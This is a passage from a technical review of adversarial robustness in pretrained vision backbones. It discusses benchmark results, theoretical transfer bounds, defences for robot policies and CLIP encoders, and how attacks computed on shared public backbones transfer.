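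Some of the lower places in the two restricted rankings mean very little. An EfficientNet with a frozen backbone ranked 10th of 80, yet its average accuracy was 1.8%, almost exactly what random guessing would score on these datasets. A model that always gives the same answer still gets a few attacked images right, so it can outrank an accurate model whose accuracy falls to zero under attack. By average accuracy, robust pretraining leads narrowly in both restricted settings. With five epochs, the best robustly pretrained model scores 25.8% and the best other model 24.2%. With a frozen backbone, the figures are 30.4% and 27.0%.

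Five epochs was also very little training. The batch size was 1,042, so one pass over the 1,020 flower photographs was a single update, and the whole run had only five. Even the run on the largest dataset had only about 35. A network can hardly acquire robustness in so few updates, so the short training favours one that is already robust.

With 50 epochs, the winner had an advantage besides its standard pretraining, since the robust backbones had trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet. Five architectures appear with both kinds of pretraining on that smaller dataset. These are their average accuracies after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning with TRADES:

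| Architecture | Standard pretraining | Robust pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, base | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| ViT, base | 41.7% | 30.9% |
| DeiT, small | 22.9% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6% | 32.8% |

Neither kind of pretraining is consistently better. For the base ConvNeXt, the choice between them changes the result by 0.7 points, while standard pretraining on ImageNet-22k instead of ImageNet-1k adds 11 points. Dataset size does not fully explain this gain, because further training on ImageNet-1k after ImageNet-22k brought the average back down to 56.7%. The loss function mattered as much as the data. Replacing TRADES with the loss function of Mądry and colleagues lowered the best backbone's score from 66.0% to 53.3%.

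This also casts doubt on the benchmark's advice to fine-tune a robust backbone with a different loss from the one used in pretraining. All five robust backbones came from adversarial training without TRADES, so changing the loss always meant switching to TRADES, which was the better loss overall.

### When robust pretraining is needed

The winning ConvNeXt seems to contradict the view that a robust model needs robust pretraining, which the experiments of Hua and colleagues had supported. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies trained their models:

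- **Perturbation size.** Hua and colleagues used 8/255, twice the benchmark's limit and the size at which constant attacks had usually failed for Ngnawé and colleagues.
- **Learning rates.** Hua and colleagues used one learning rate for the whole network. The benchmark tuned separate rates for the backbone and the head, so a new head could learn quickly without large, damaging changes to the backbone.
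- **Tuning.** The benchmark spent up to 140 minutes searching for good settings for each configuration, which gives a difficult starting point a better chance.
- **Adaptation method.** In both studies, standard weights did badly when most of the network was frozen.

The length of training matters too. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that pretraining without adversarial attacks gave no substantial robustness, but they fine-tuned for only five epochs. Robust pretraining also gives the best results in the benchmark at five epochs.

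Ngnawé and colleagues' results still conflict with the benchmark's. On the aircraft dataset at 4/255, they got far higher robust accuracy from a robustly pretrained Swin than from a standard one, even with epsilon-scheduling. The 4/255 attack counts for only a fifth of the benchmark's average, and clean images and common faults count for another two fifths. A standard backbone could therefore have a higher average than a robust one and still be less accurate under the attack it was trained against.

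A strong standard backbone is a reasonable choice for a user with a few thousand images, a perturbation limit of 4/255 and time to tune a full run. Robust pretraining is much harder to replace when the run is short, the backbone stays frozen or the attacks reach 8/255.

### When a robust pretraining run pays for itself

Suppose an organisation cannot download a suitable robust backbone and is thinking of training one. Whether this saves computing depends on how many tasks will use it. The example below makes four assumptions:

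- Robust pretraining takes 100 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, or 128 million attacked images.
- An attacked image costs the same in pretraining and on the target task, with the same network, image size and number of attack steps.
- Five epochs of robust fine-tuning from the new backbone are as good as 50 or 100 epochs of adversarial training from the alternative weights.
- Each task needs only one training run.

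Huang and colleagues report about 20 minutes per ImageNet epoch on four H100 graphics cards, using three attack steps. At that speed, 100 epochs of pretraining take 133 card-hours. If each task has m images and the robust backbone saves s epochs per task, the computing saved equals the computing used for pretraining after 128 million / (m × s) tasks.

| Images per task | Epochs without robust pretraining | Epochs with it | Card time saved per task | Tasks to break even |
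|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100 | 5 | 4.9 hours | 27 |
| 3,334 | 50 | 5 | 9 minutes | 854 |
| 25 | 50 | 5 | 4 seconds | about 114,000 |

The 50,000-image row has some support, because Hendrycks and colleagues got better robustness from five epochs after robust pretraining than from 100 epochs starting from random weights. The 3,334-image row, which matches the size of the benchmark's aircraft dataset, is too favourable to robust pretraining. On that dataset, even robust backbones did far worse with five epochs than with 50, and robust pretraining saves no epochs if both starting points need 50.

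Tuning, by contrast, lowers the break-even points to 2, 43 and about 5,700 tasks if each task takes 20 trial runs. For the field station, four seconds of computing don't matter, and the reason to use a robust backbone is accuracy. If the station can download one, it doesn't have to do the pretraining itself.

Training from scratch on generated images takes much more computing per task. At Huang and colleagues' rate of about two minutes per CIFAR epoch on four cards, a 2,000-epoch run takes 267 card-hours, twice as many as the whole ImageNet run, not counting the time needed to generate the images. Their network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 11 points higher than that of Hua and colleagues' robustly pretrained Swin, even though it was tested against AutoAttack and the Swin only against PGD.

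## One robust model for many tasks: guarantees and shared weaknesses

Robust pretraining is worthwhile only if the robustness carries over to the tasks that reuse the backbone. In experiments so far, robustness often carried over when the backbone stayed frozen, but mostly disappeared after full fine-tuning on clean images. Researchers have since proved that robustness carries over under certain conditions, and have tried robust pretraining on robots and on models that combine images with text. Reuse also creates a security risk, because an attacker can study a public backbone and prepare perturbations for every model that starts from it.

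### How far an attack can move the features

A linear head receives only an image's features, so an attack on the pixels can change the prediction only by moving those features. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2023), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, derived two bounds from this. Let g(x) be the features of an image and w_c the head's weights for class c. If the network classifies a photograph as a heron, a perturbation δ changes the heron's lead over the tern by

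(w_heron − w_tern) · (g(x + δ) − g(x)).

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The prediction therefore cannot switch to tern as long as

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ < (lead over tern) / ‖w_heron − w_tern‖₂.

Suppose the heron's score is 3 points higher than the tern's, and the difference between their weight vectors has length 2. The features then have to move by at least 1.5 before the tern's score can catch up. If no allowed perturbation moves them by more than 1, none can change the prediction from heron to tern. If the same check passes for the other three species, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction at all.

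Nern and colleagues define the adversarial sensitivity score as the largest change an attack can cause in each image's features, averaged over a dataset. Under the second bound, an attack can raise the average cross-entropy loss by at most twice this score times the length of the head's longest class-weight vector. Smaller head weights therefore tighten the bound, which is an argument for weight decay in linear probing.

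The bounds hold for any pretraining method and assume little beyond a linear head and a loss that changes at a limited rate as the head's outputs change. The score needs no labels, so the field station could compute it on unsorted photographs before training a head.

However, the bounds are loose. With a robust CIFAR-100 backbone and a new head for CIFAR-10, the second bound allows the loss to rise by up to 8.6, but the measured rise was 0.74. A measured score also depends on the strength of the attack, so a low score is good evidence of robustness but not proof.

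Nern and colleagues used linear probing to adapt two robustly pretrained backbones to three new datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothes, and Intel Image contains photographs of landscapes and buildings. The last column gives the share of images for which the first bound guaranteed the prediction.

| Backbone | New dataset | Sensitivity score | Clean | Robust | Guaranteed |
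|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

On their own pretraining data, the two backbones scored 1.0 and 1.27. The ImageNet backbone kept its robustness on the Intel photographs, where its score rose only to 2.75. It lost all of its robustness on Fashion-MNIST, with a score of 53.2. Clean accuracy did not predict this. The experiment used its own attack settings, so its robust accuracies cannot be ranked against results at 4/255 or 8/255.

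Scores are comparable only for the same backbone, because doubling every feature and halving every head weight would double the score without changing any predictions.

The score also describes only the frozen backbone, because full fine-tuning changes the features. Full fine-tuning raised the ImageNet backbone's robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 0% to 63.5%, but lowered the CIFAR-100 backbone's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.2% to 3.9%. Nern and colleagues suggest that a high score may indicate when a backbone needs fine-tuning to be robust on the new task.

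### Adversarial training on several source tasks

The sensitivity score applies to a finished backbone. In *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2024) asked how much data it takes to produce a good one. They first adversarially train one backbone together with a separate head for each source task. They then freeze the backbone and adversarially train a head for the new task on top of it. This is robust multi-task pretraining followed by adversarial linear probing, so the new task still needs some adversarial training.

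Let t be the number of source tasks, n the number of examples in each and m the number of examples of the new task. An image has d pixel values and k features. Without constants and logarithms, the robust loss on the new task exceeds the best achievable one by at most

(1/ν) · √( d·C_head/n + d·C_backbone/(n·t) ) + √( k·C_head/m ) + η.

C_head and C_backbone measure how complex the heads and the backbone can be, and ν and η describe how the source tasks relate to the new one.

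The backbone is by far the most complex part, and all n·t source examples help train it. Each source head learns from only its own n examples, so adding tasks helps less and less. If the backbone is 1,000 times as complex as a head and n is fixed, going from 10 source tasks to 100 cuts the first square root by two thirds, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts it by only a quarter. Dividing a fixed collection of images into more tasks makes the bound worse, unless the additional tasks are more diverse.

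The new task's own term contains k instead of d, because its head works with features. For a ResNet-50 and a 224 × 224 colour image, k is 2,048 and d is 150,528. In the theory, the new task therefore needs far fewer examples than learning the backbone would. But with the station's 25 photographs, k/m is about 82, which makes the bound too loose to guarantee anything.

Diversity has a precise meaning here. Take any backbone, give it the best possible heads, and measure how far its robust loss falls short of the best achievable one. The source tasks are diverse with respect to the new task if

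(shortfall on the new task) ≤ (1/ν) · (average shortfall on the source tasks) + η.

Suppose every source task separates birds by beak shape, and the station's species differ only in leg colour. A backbone that ignores leg colour would do perfectly on the source tasks and fail on the new one. The inequality then holds only with a large η, and the bound becomes useless. Unlike the diversity coefficient used to compare meta-learning with pretraining, this measure depends on the new task as well as the source tasks.

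Watkins and colleagues also prove a faster rate for smooth losses. If some backbone and heads can resist the attack perfectly, the square roots disappear from the bound, so ten times as many examples cut it to a tenth instead of about a third.

The theory requires strong assumptions. All tasks must draw their images from the same distribution and differ only in how those images are labelled, and one backbone must be the best choice for all of them. A task with thermal images would violate the first assumption if the source tasks used ordinary photographs. Training must also find the lowest possible adversarial loss, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network.

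### Learning a robust classifier from clean examples

A third result needs no adversarial training on the new task. It uses in-context learning, in which a transformer receives a few labelled examples in its input and classifies a new example, the query, without changing its weights. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) proves that adversarial pretraining can make such a model robust on new tasks when the labelled examples are clean and only the query is perturbed.

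The proof covers linear transformers, which omit the usual softmax function from their attention layers. Each task has two classes whose inputs form bell-shaped clouds on opposite sides of the origin. Every task uses the same pair of clouds, rotated randomly, and the model must infer the rotation from the examples. The attacker may move the query by a limited distance, which must be smaller than the distance from the origin to the centre of a cloud.

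With T pretraining tasks and N examples per task, the error under attack exceeds the lowest possible one by at most a constant times

1/√T + 1/N.

"Lowest possible" means the robust error of the best possible classifier, even one designed with full knowledge of the task. Both T and N have to grow for the bound to reach zero. The transformer also needs at least as many layers as there are different variances among the directions that help to separate the classes.

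Standard pretraining leaves a gap that remains even with unlimited tasks and examples. An example with two features shows why. The first has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The best classifier for clean inputs weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, so it relies mostly on the second, which is weak but steady. The best robust classifier adds a constant to each variance before dividing, and this constant is 1 if the attacker can move the input by a distance of 0.54.

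| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs | 1 and 20 | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Best under attack | 0.50 and 0.20 | 86.0% | 69.2% |

A small perturbation is enough to reverse the second feature, so the robust classifier relies on the first and loses almost 13 points of clean accuracy. Kumano proves that some loss of clean accuracy can remain even with unlimited data. If all the variances are equal, however, both classifiers weight the features in the same proportions and standard pretraining is already optimal.

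Robust prediction also needs more examples in the input. To come equally close to the best possible error, ordinary prediction needs one example, while robust prediction needs a number proportional to √d. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap for ordinary training.

Kumano then tested six-layer transformers with normal softmax attention on real images. Each task had two classes, and none of the test classes had appeared in training. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. Always choosing the same class would score 50%, so only the Caltech-256 result shows useful robustness.

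The theory covers only new tasks that are rotations of one another. A new set of bird species would change the shape of the data clouds as well as their orientation. Kumano lists tasks with different means and variances as an open problem.

### Reusing a defence between robot policies

In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more practical test on robot policies. They studied vision-language-action policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They started from policies that others might already have defended and tested whether the defence could protect a policy for different tasks.

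Let θ be the weights of a policy's visual backbone, θ_robust the weights after robust fine-tuning, and Δ = θ_robust − θ the change between them. Zhang and colleagues added Δ to the backbone of a policy for other tasks, without further training. This addition makes sense only because all the backbones had the same architecture and starting weights, so each number in Δ corresponds to the same position in every network.

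The experiments used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten manipulation tasks. They took defences from the Spatial and Object suites and applied them to policies for the Goal and Long suites. The attack placed an adversarial patch in the view of both cameras. A patch can change its pixels by a large amount, so these results are not comparable with robust accuracies at a small epsilon. Each figure is the share of 500 attempts that succeeded. In the "fixed" columns, the patch targeted the original policy, and in the "new" columns it targeted the defended one.

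| Defence | Goal, clean | Goal, fixed | Goal, new | Long, clean | Long, fixed | Long, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Δ from Spatial | 93.0% | 87.2% | 72.6% | 90.2% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Average of both Δ | 94.6% | 76.6% | 61.4% | 90.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| Rescaled average | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| Robust fine-tuning on the target | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

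The Spatial defence alone raised success on Goal from 22.2% to 87.2%. Part of that gain came from the old patch no longer fitting the changed policy, and a new patch reduced success to 72.6%. On Long, a new patch removed more than half of the gain. The "new" columns are the better measure of robustness to an attacker who knows about the defence.

Averaging the two defences worked less well than using the Spatial one alone. The two differences pointed in almost unrelated directions (cosine similarity 0.09), so their average was only 74% as long as a typical difference. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the average to the typical length without changing its direction. The result came close to robust fine-tuning on the target, but needed no attacks on it. Lengthening the change further, to twice the length of the plain average, reduced success on Long to 54.4% under the fixed patch and 76.8% without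 an attack.

A transferred defence protects only against the attacks that the original covered. On an older policy, OpenVLA, a defence trained against the usual patches raised success on Goal from 0% to 59.2% under those patches. Under a different attack, which disrupts the network's attention, it raised success to only 2.0%. Defences trained with another method, SARF, gave 72.4% and 71.8% respectively.

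Zhang and colleagues also ran 100 trials per task and condition on a real robot arm with printed patches. Averaged over four tasks, the arm succeeded in 68.0% of trials without a patch and 20.3% with one. The rescaled average of two defences from other tasks raised the success rate with a patch to 45.8%, close to the 48.5% from robust fine-tuning on each task. Both were still far below the rate without a patch.

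### Robust CLIP encoders

CLIP may be the most widely shared image backbone. Its image and text encoders produce features in the same space, so it can sort photographs into new classes without training on them, by comparing each photograph's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a heron". According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), most large vision-language models also use CLIP's image encoder. A single round of robust fine-tuning could therefore protect many systems.

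TeCoA, the first method to try this, adversarially fine-tunes the image encoder using labelled images. Later methods, such as FARE and Sim-CLIP, don't use labels. Users can then replace the ordinary encoder with a robust one without changing the rest of the system. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tests such replacements in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and captions them.

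Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, also changed only LLaVA's image encoder. They chose 500 questions that the system answered correctly with each of four encoders, then attacked the images with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. The attack made 35.0% of the answers wrong with ordinary CLIP, 13.8% with FARE, 13.8% with TeCoA and 12.8% with Sim-CLIP. The encoders' robustness carried over to question answering. Because every question was one that all four systems answered correctly before the attack, the test does not measure how much clean accuracy the robust encoders lose.

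Other work suggests that the loss matters. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on difficult natural variations in classification, segmentation (outlining objects in an image) and question answering. Robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases, so resistance to small computed perturbations does not imply resistance to unusual but natural images.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) traces part of the problem to the fine-tuning data. Robust fine-tuning usually relies on one classification dataset as a stand-in for all later tasks. This differs greatly from CLIP's pretraining on captioned images, and it weakens the encoder and limits how far its robustness transfers. The paper proposes adversarial fine-tuning that more closely resembles the original pretraining.

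A more compute-intensive alternative is to use adversarial training during pretraining. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) examines AdvXL, a family of encoders adversarially pretrained on web-scale images and text and then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. The large AdvXL encoders kept strong CLIP-like accuracy on classes they had not trained on, which the paper attributes to the web-scale pretraining. This agrees with the bound of Watkins and colleagues, in which a broad range of source tasks helps, although the bound does not cover this kind of training.

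### Attacks computed on a public backbone

An attacker usually cannot access the weights of a private classifier. But if the classifier started from public weights, the attacker can compute perturbations on the public model and hope they also work on the private one. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) measured how much this shared starting point helps the attacker.

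They used perturbations computed on a source network, for similar images with the same labels, to compare three ways of training a target network. In the first, both networks started from random weights. In the second, both were fine-tuned from a third network. In the third, the target was fine-tuned directly from the source.

In one experiment, the source network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and the target had only 74 training images from USPS, another set of handwritten digits. Under a one-step attack with a perturbation of about 16/255, the target trained from scratch kept more than 80% accuracy, the one that shared an ancestor with the source kept 70.59%, and the one fine-tuned from the source kept 17.53%. So a user with few examples, who has the most to gain from pretrained weights, can also be easy to attack through them.

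Starting from a more similar task improved accuracy but also made attacks transfer more often. With the same number of source images, a network for MNIST was more accurate when initialised from a network trained on USPS digits than from one trained on photographed house numbers, but perturbations from the USPS network also fooled it more often.

The study found the opposite effect for attacks computed directly on the target. In a transfer from house numbers to MNIST, again at about 16/255, the fine-tuned network kept 84.96% accuracy and the one trained from scratch kept 50.86%. Because the attack took only one step, this is weak evidence that fine-tuning improves robustness. On the USPS task, perturbations computed on the source network did more damage than those computed on the target. An attacker with full access could have used either, so the direct attack must have overstated the target's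 robustness.

### Adding encoders the attacker does not know

The 2020 attack needed a source network with the same labels as the target. Newer attacks change an encoder's features directly, so they work without knowledge of the later task. Robust fine-tuning helps against them but lowers clean accuracy. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports that one such method, Gen-AF, raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% and lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%.

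Their own method, ZePAD, combines three encoders. Two are public encoders from different kinds of self-supervised pretraining, both adversarially fine-tuned. The third is trained locally on clean images only. Each has its own head, and the final prediction gives more weight to a more confident head. If m is a head's highest class probability, its weight is proportional to

m · exp(3(m − 0.5)).

If the three heads' highest probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, they receive weights of 70%, 19% and 12%. The locally trained encoder tends to be the most confident on clean images and the robust ones on attacked images, so the weights shift without anyone having to identify the attack.

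Lei and colleagues tested ZePAD with perturbations of up to 10/255, computed by an attacker who knows how one of the public encoders was pretrained. The table shows averages over 11 kinds of self-supervised pretraining on CIFAR-10, all with a ResNet-18. The middle columns are for ZePAD tuned on the task's own dataset, and the last two are for ZePAD tuned once on CIFAR-10 and then reused. STL10 contains everyday photographs, GTSRB contains traffic signs, and SVHN contains house numbers.

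| Task | Undefended, clean | Undefended, robust | Own data, clean | Own data, robust | Reused, clean | Reused, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 82.63% | 52.03% | 82.51% | 73.13% | 84.86% | 73.19% |
| GTSRB | 79.18% | 17.22% | 94.51% | 74.93% | 83.30% | 55.00% |
| SVHN | 66.41% | 13.11% | 94.59% | 86.97% | 77.12% | 59.47% |

On STL10, which resembles CIFAR-10, reusing one tuned set of encoders worked as well as tuning on the task's own data. On house numbers, reuse gave 17 points lower clean accuracy and 27 points lower robust accuracy than such tuning, though both accuracies were still higher than without a defence.

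The gains in clean accuracy come mainly from the additional, locally trained encoder. In a test on photographs of animals, ZePAD reached 91.66% clean accuracy with that encoder and 84.51% without it, slightly less than the undefended model's 85.01%. "Zero sacrifice" therefore means that this third network makes up for the accuracy that the other two lose in robust fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would give the undefended model more encoders too.

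Much of the protection in the same test depends on the attacker not knowing all three encoders. Even without adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 35.46% to 59.40%, because the attacker had computed the perturbations on only one encoder. The full method reached 74.71%. An attacker who knew all three encoders could target them together, which would be a harder test.

### Sensitive regions shared by robust models

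Mixing different encoders helps only if they have different weaknesses, and robust training seems to make their weaknesses more alike. Wang and colleagues compared four ordinary ImageNet classifiers (a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt, a ViT and a Swin) with four adversarially trained ones of the same types. For each image, they labelled every pixel value by whether increasing it would raise the loss, lower it or hardly change it. They then measured how well these labels agreed between networks.

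Maps from ordinary networks barely agreed with one another or with those from robust networks, but maps from robust networks agreed with one another even across architectures. The sensitive areas in the robust networks' maps were concentrated on the objects in the image. These networks are robust because they ignore much of the background and fine detail, so the pixels that still matter are similar in all of them.

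The practical effect on classifiers was small. With ten steps of PGD at 4/255, perturbations computed on one robust classifier fooled another 5.8% of the time on average. Direct attacks on the robust classifiers succeeded between 14.2% and 42.0% of the time, so transferred perturbations were on average about a fifth as effective. The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", fits its results for purifiers much better. These defences are designed to remove perturbations before an ordinary network classifies the image. Attacks computed through one purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across eight others and the undefended classifier.

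Attackers may also be able to use robust models against other systems. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 networks and found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks transferred significantly better than those from ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues saw the same tendency with perturbations of size 16/255. PGD on a robust Swin fooled the four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time, while PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other three 6.2% of the time. They caution that perturbations this large succeed partly by degrading the image, which is why their main tests used 4/255.

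The four robust classifiers have different architectures, so they cannot share starting weights. The robust CLIP encoders do share them, and the risk from transferred attacks was greater.Perturbations computed on ordinary CLIP fooled LLaVA at most 0.6% of the time when it used a robust encoder, even though all three robust encoders had started from CLIP. Robust fine-tuning had therefore almost eliminated the threat from attacks computed on the starting model, which worked so well against ordinary fine-tuning in 2020. But perturbations computed on FARE fooled the system with Sim-CLIP 11.6% of the time, nearly as often as a direct attack on Sim-CLIP (12.8%). Perturbations computed on Sim-CLIP fooled the system with FARE 11.8% of the time, compared with 13.8% for a direct attack. Between TeCoA and either of the other two, transferred attacks were about half as effective as direct ones. FARE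 and Sim-CLIP both use robust fine-tuning without labels, so their similar training probably contributes to the transfer between them, along with their common start. Keeping secret which of these two encoders a system uses would give its owner almost no protection.
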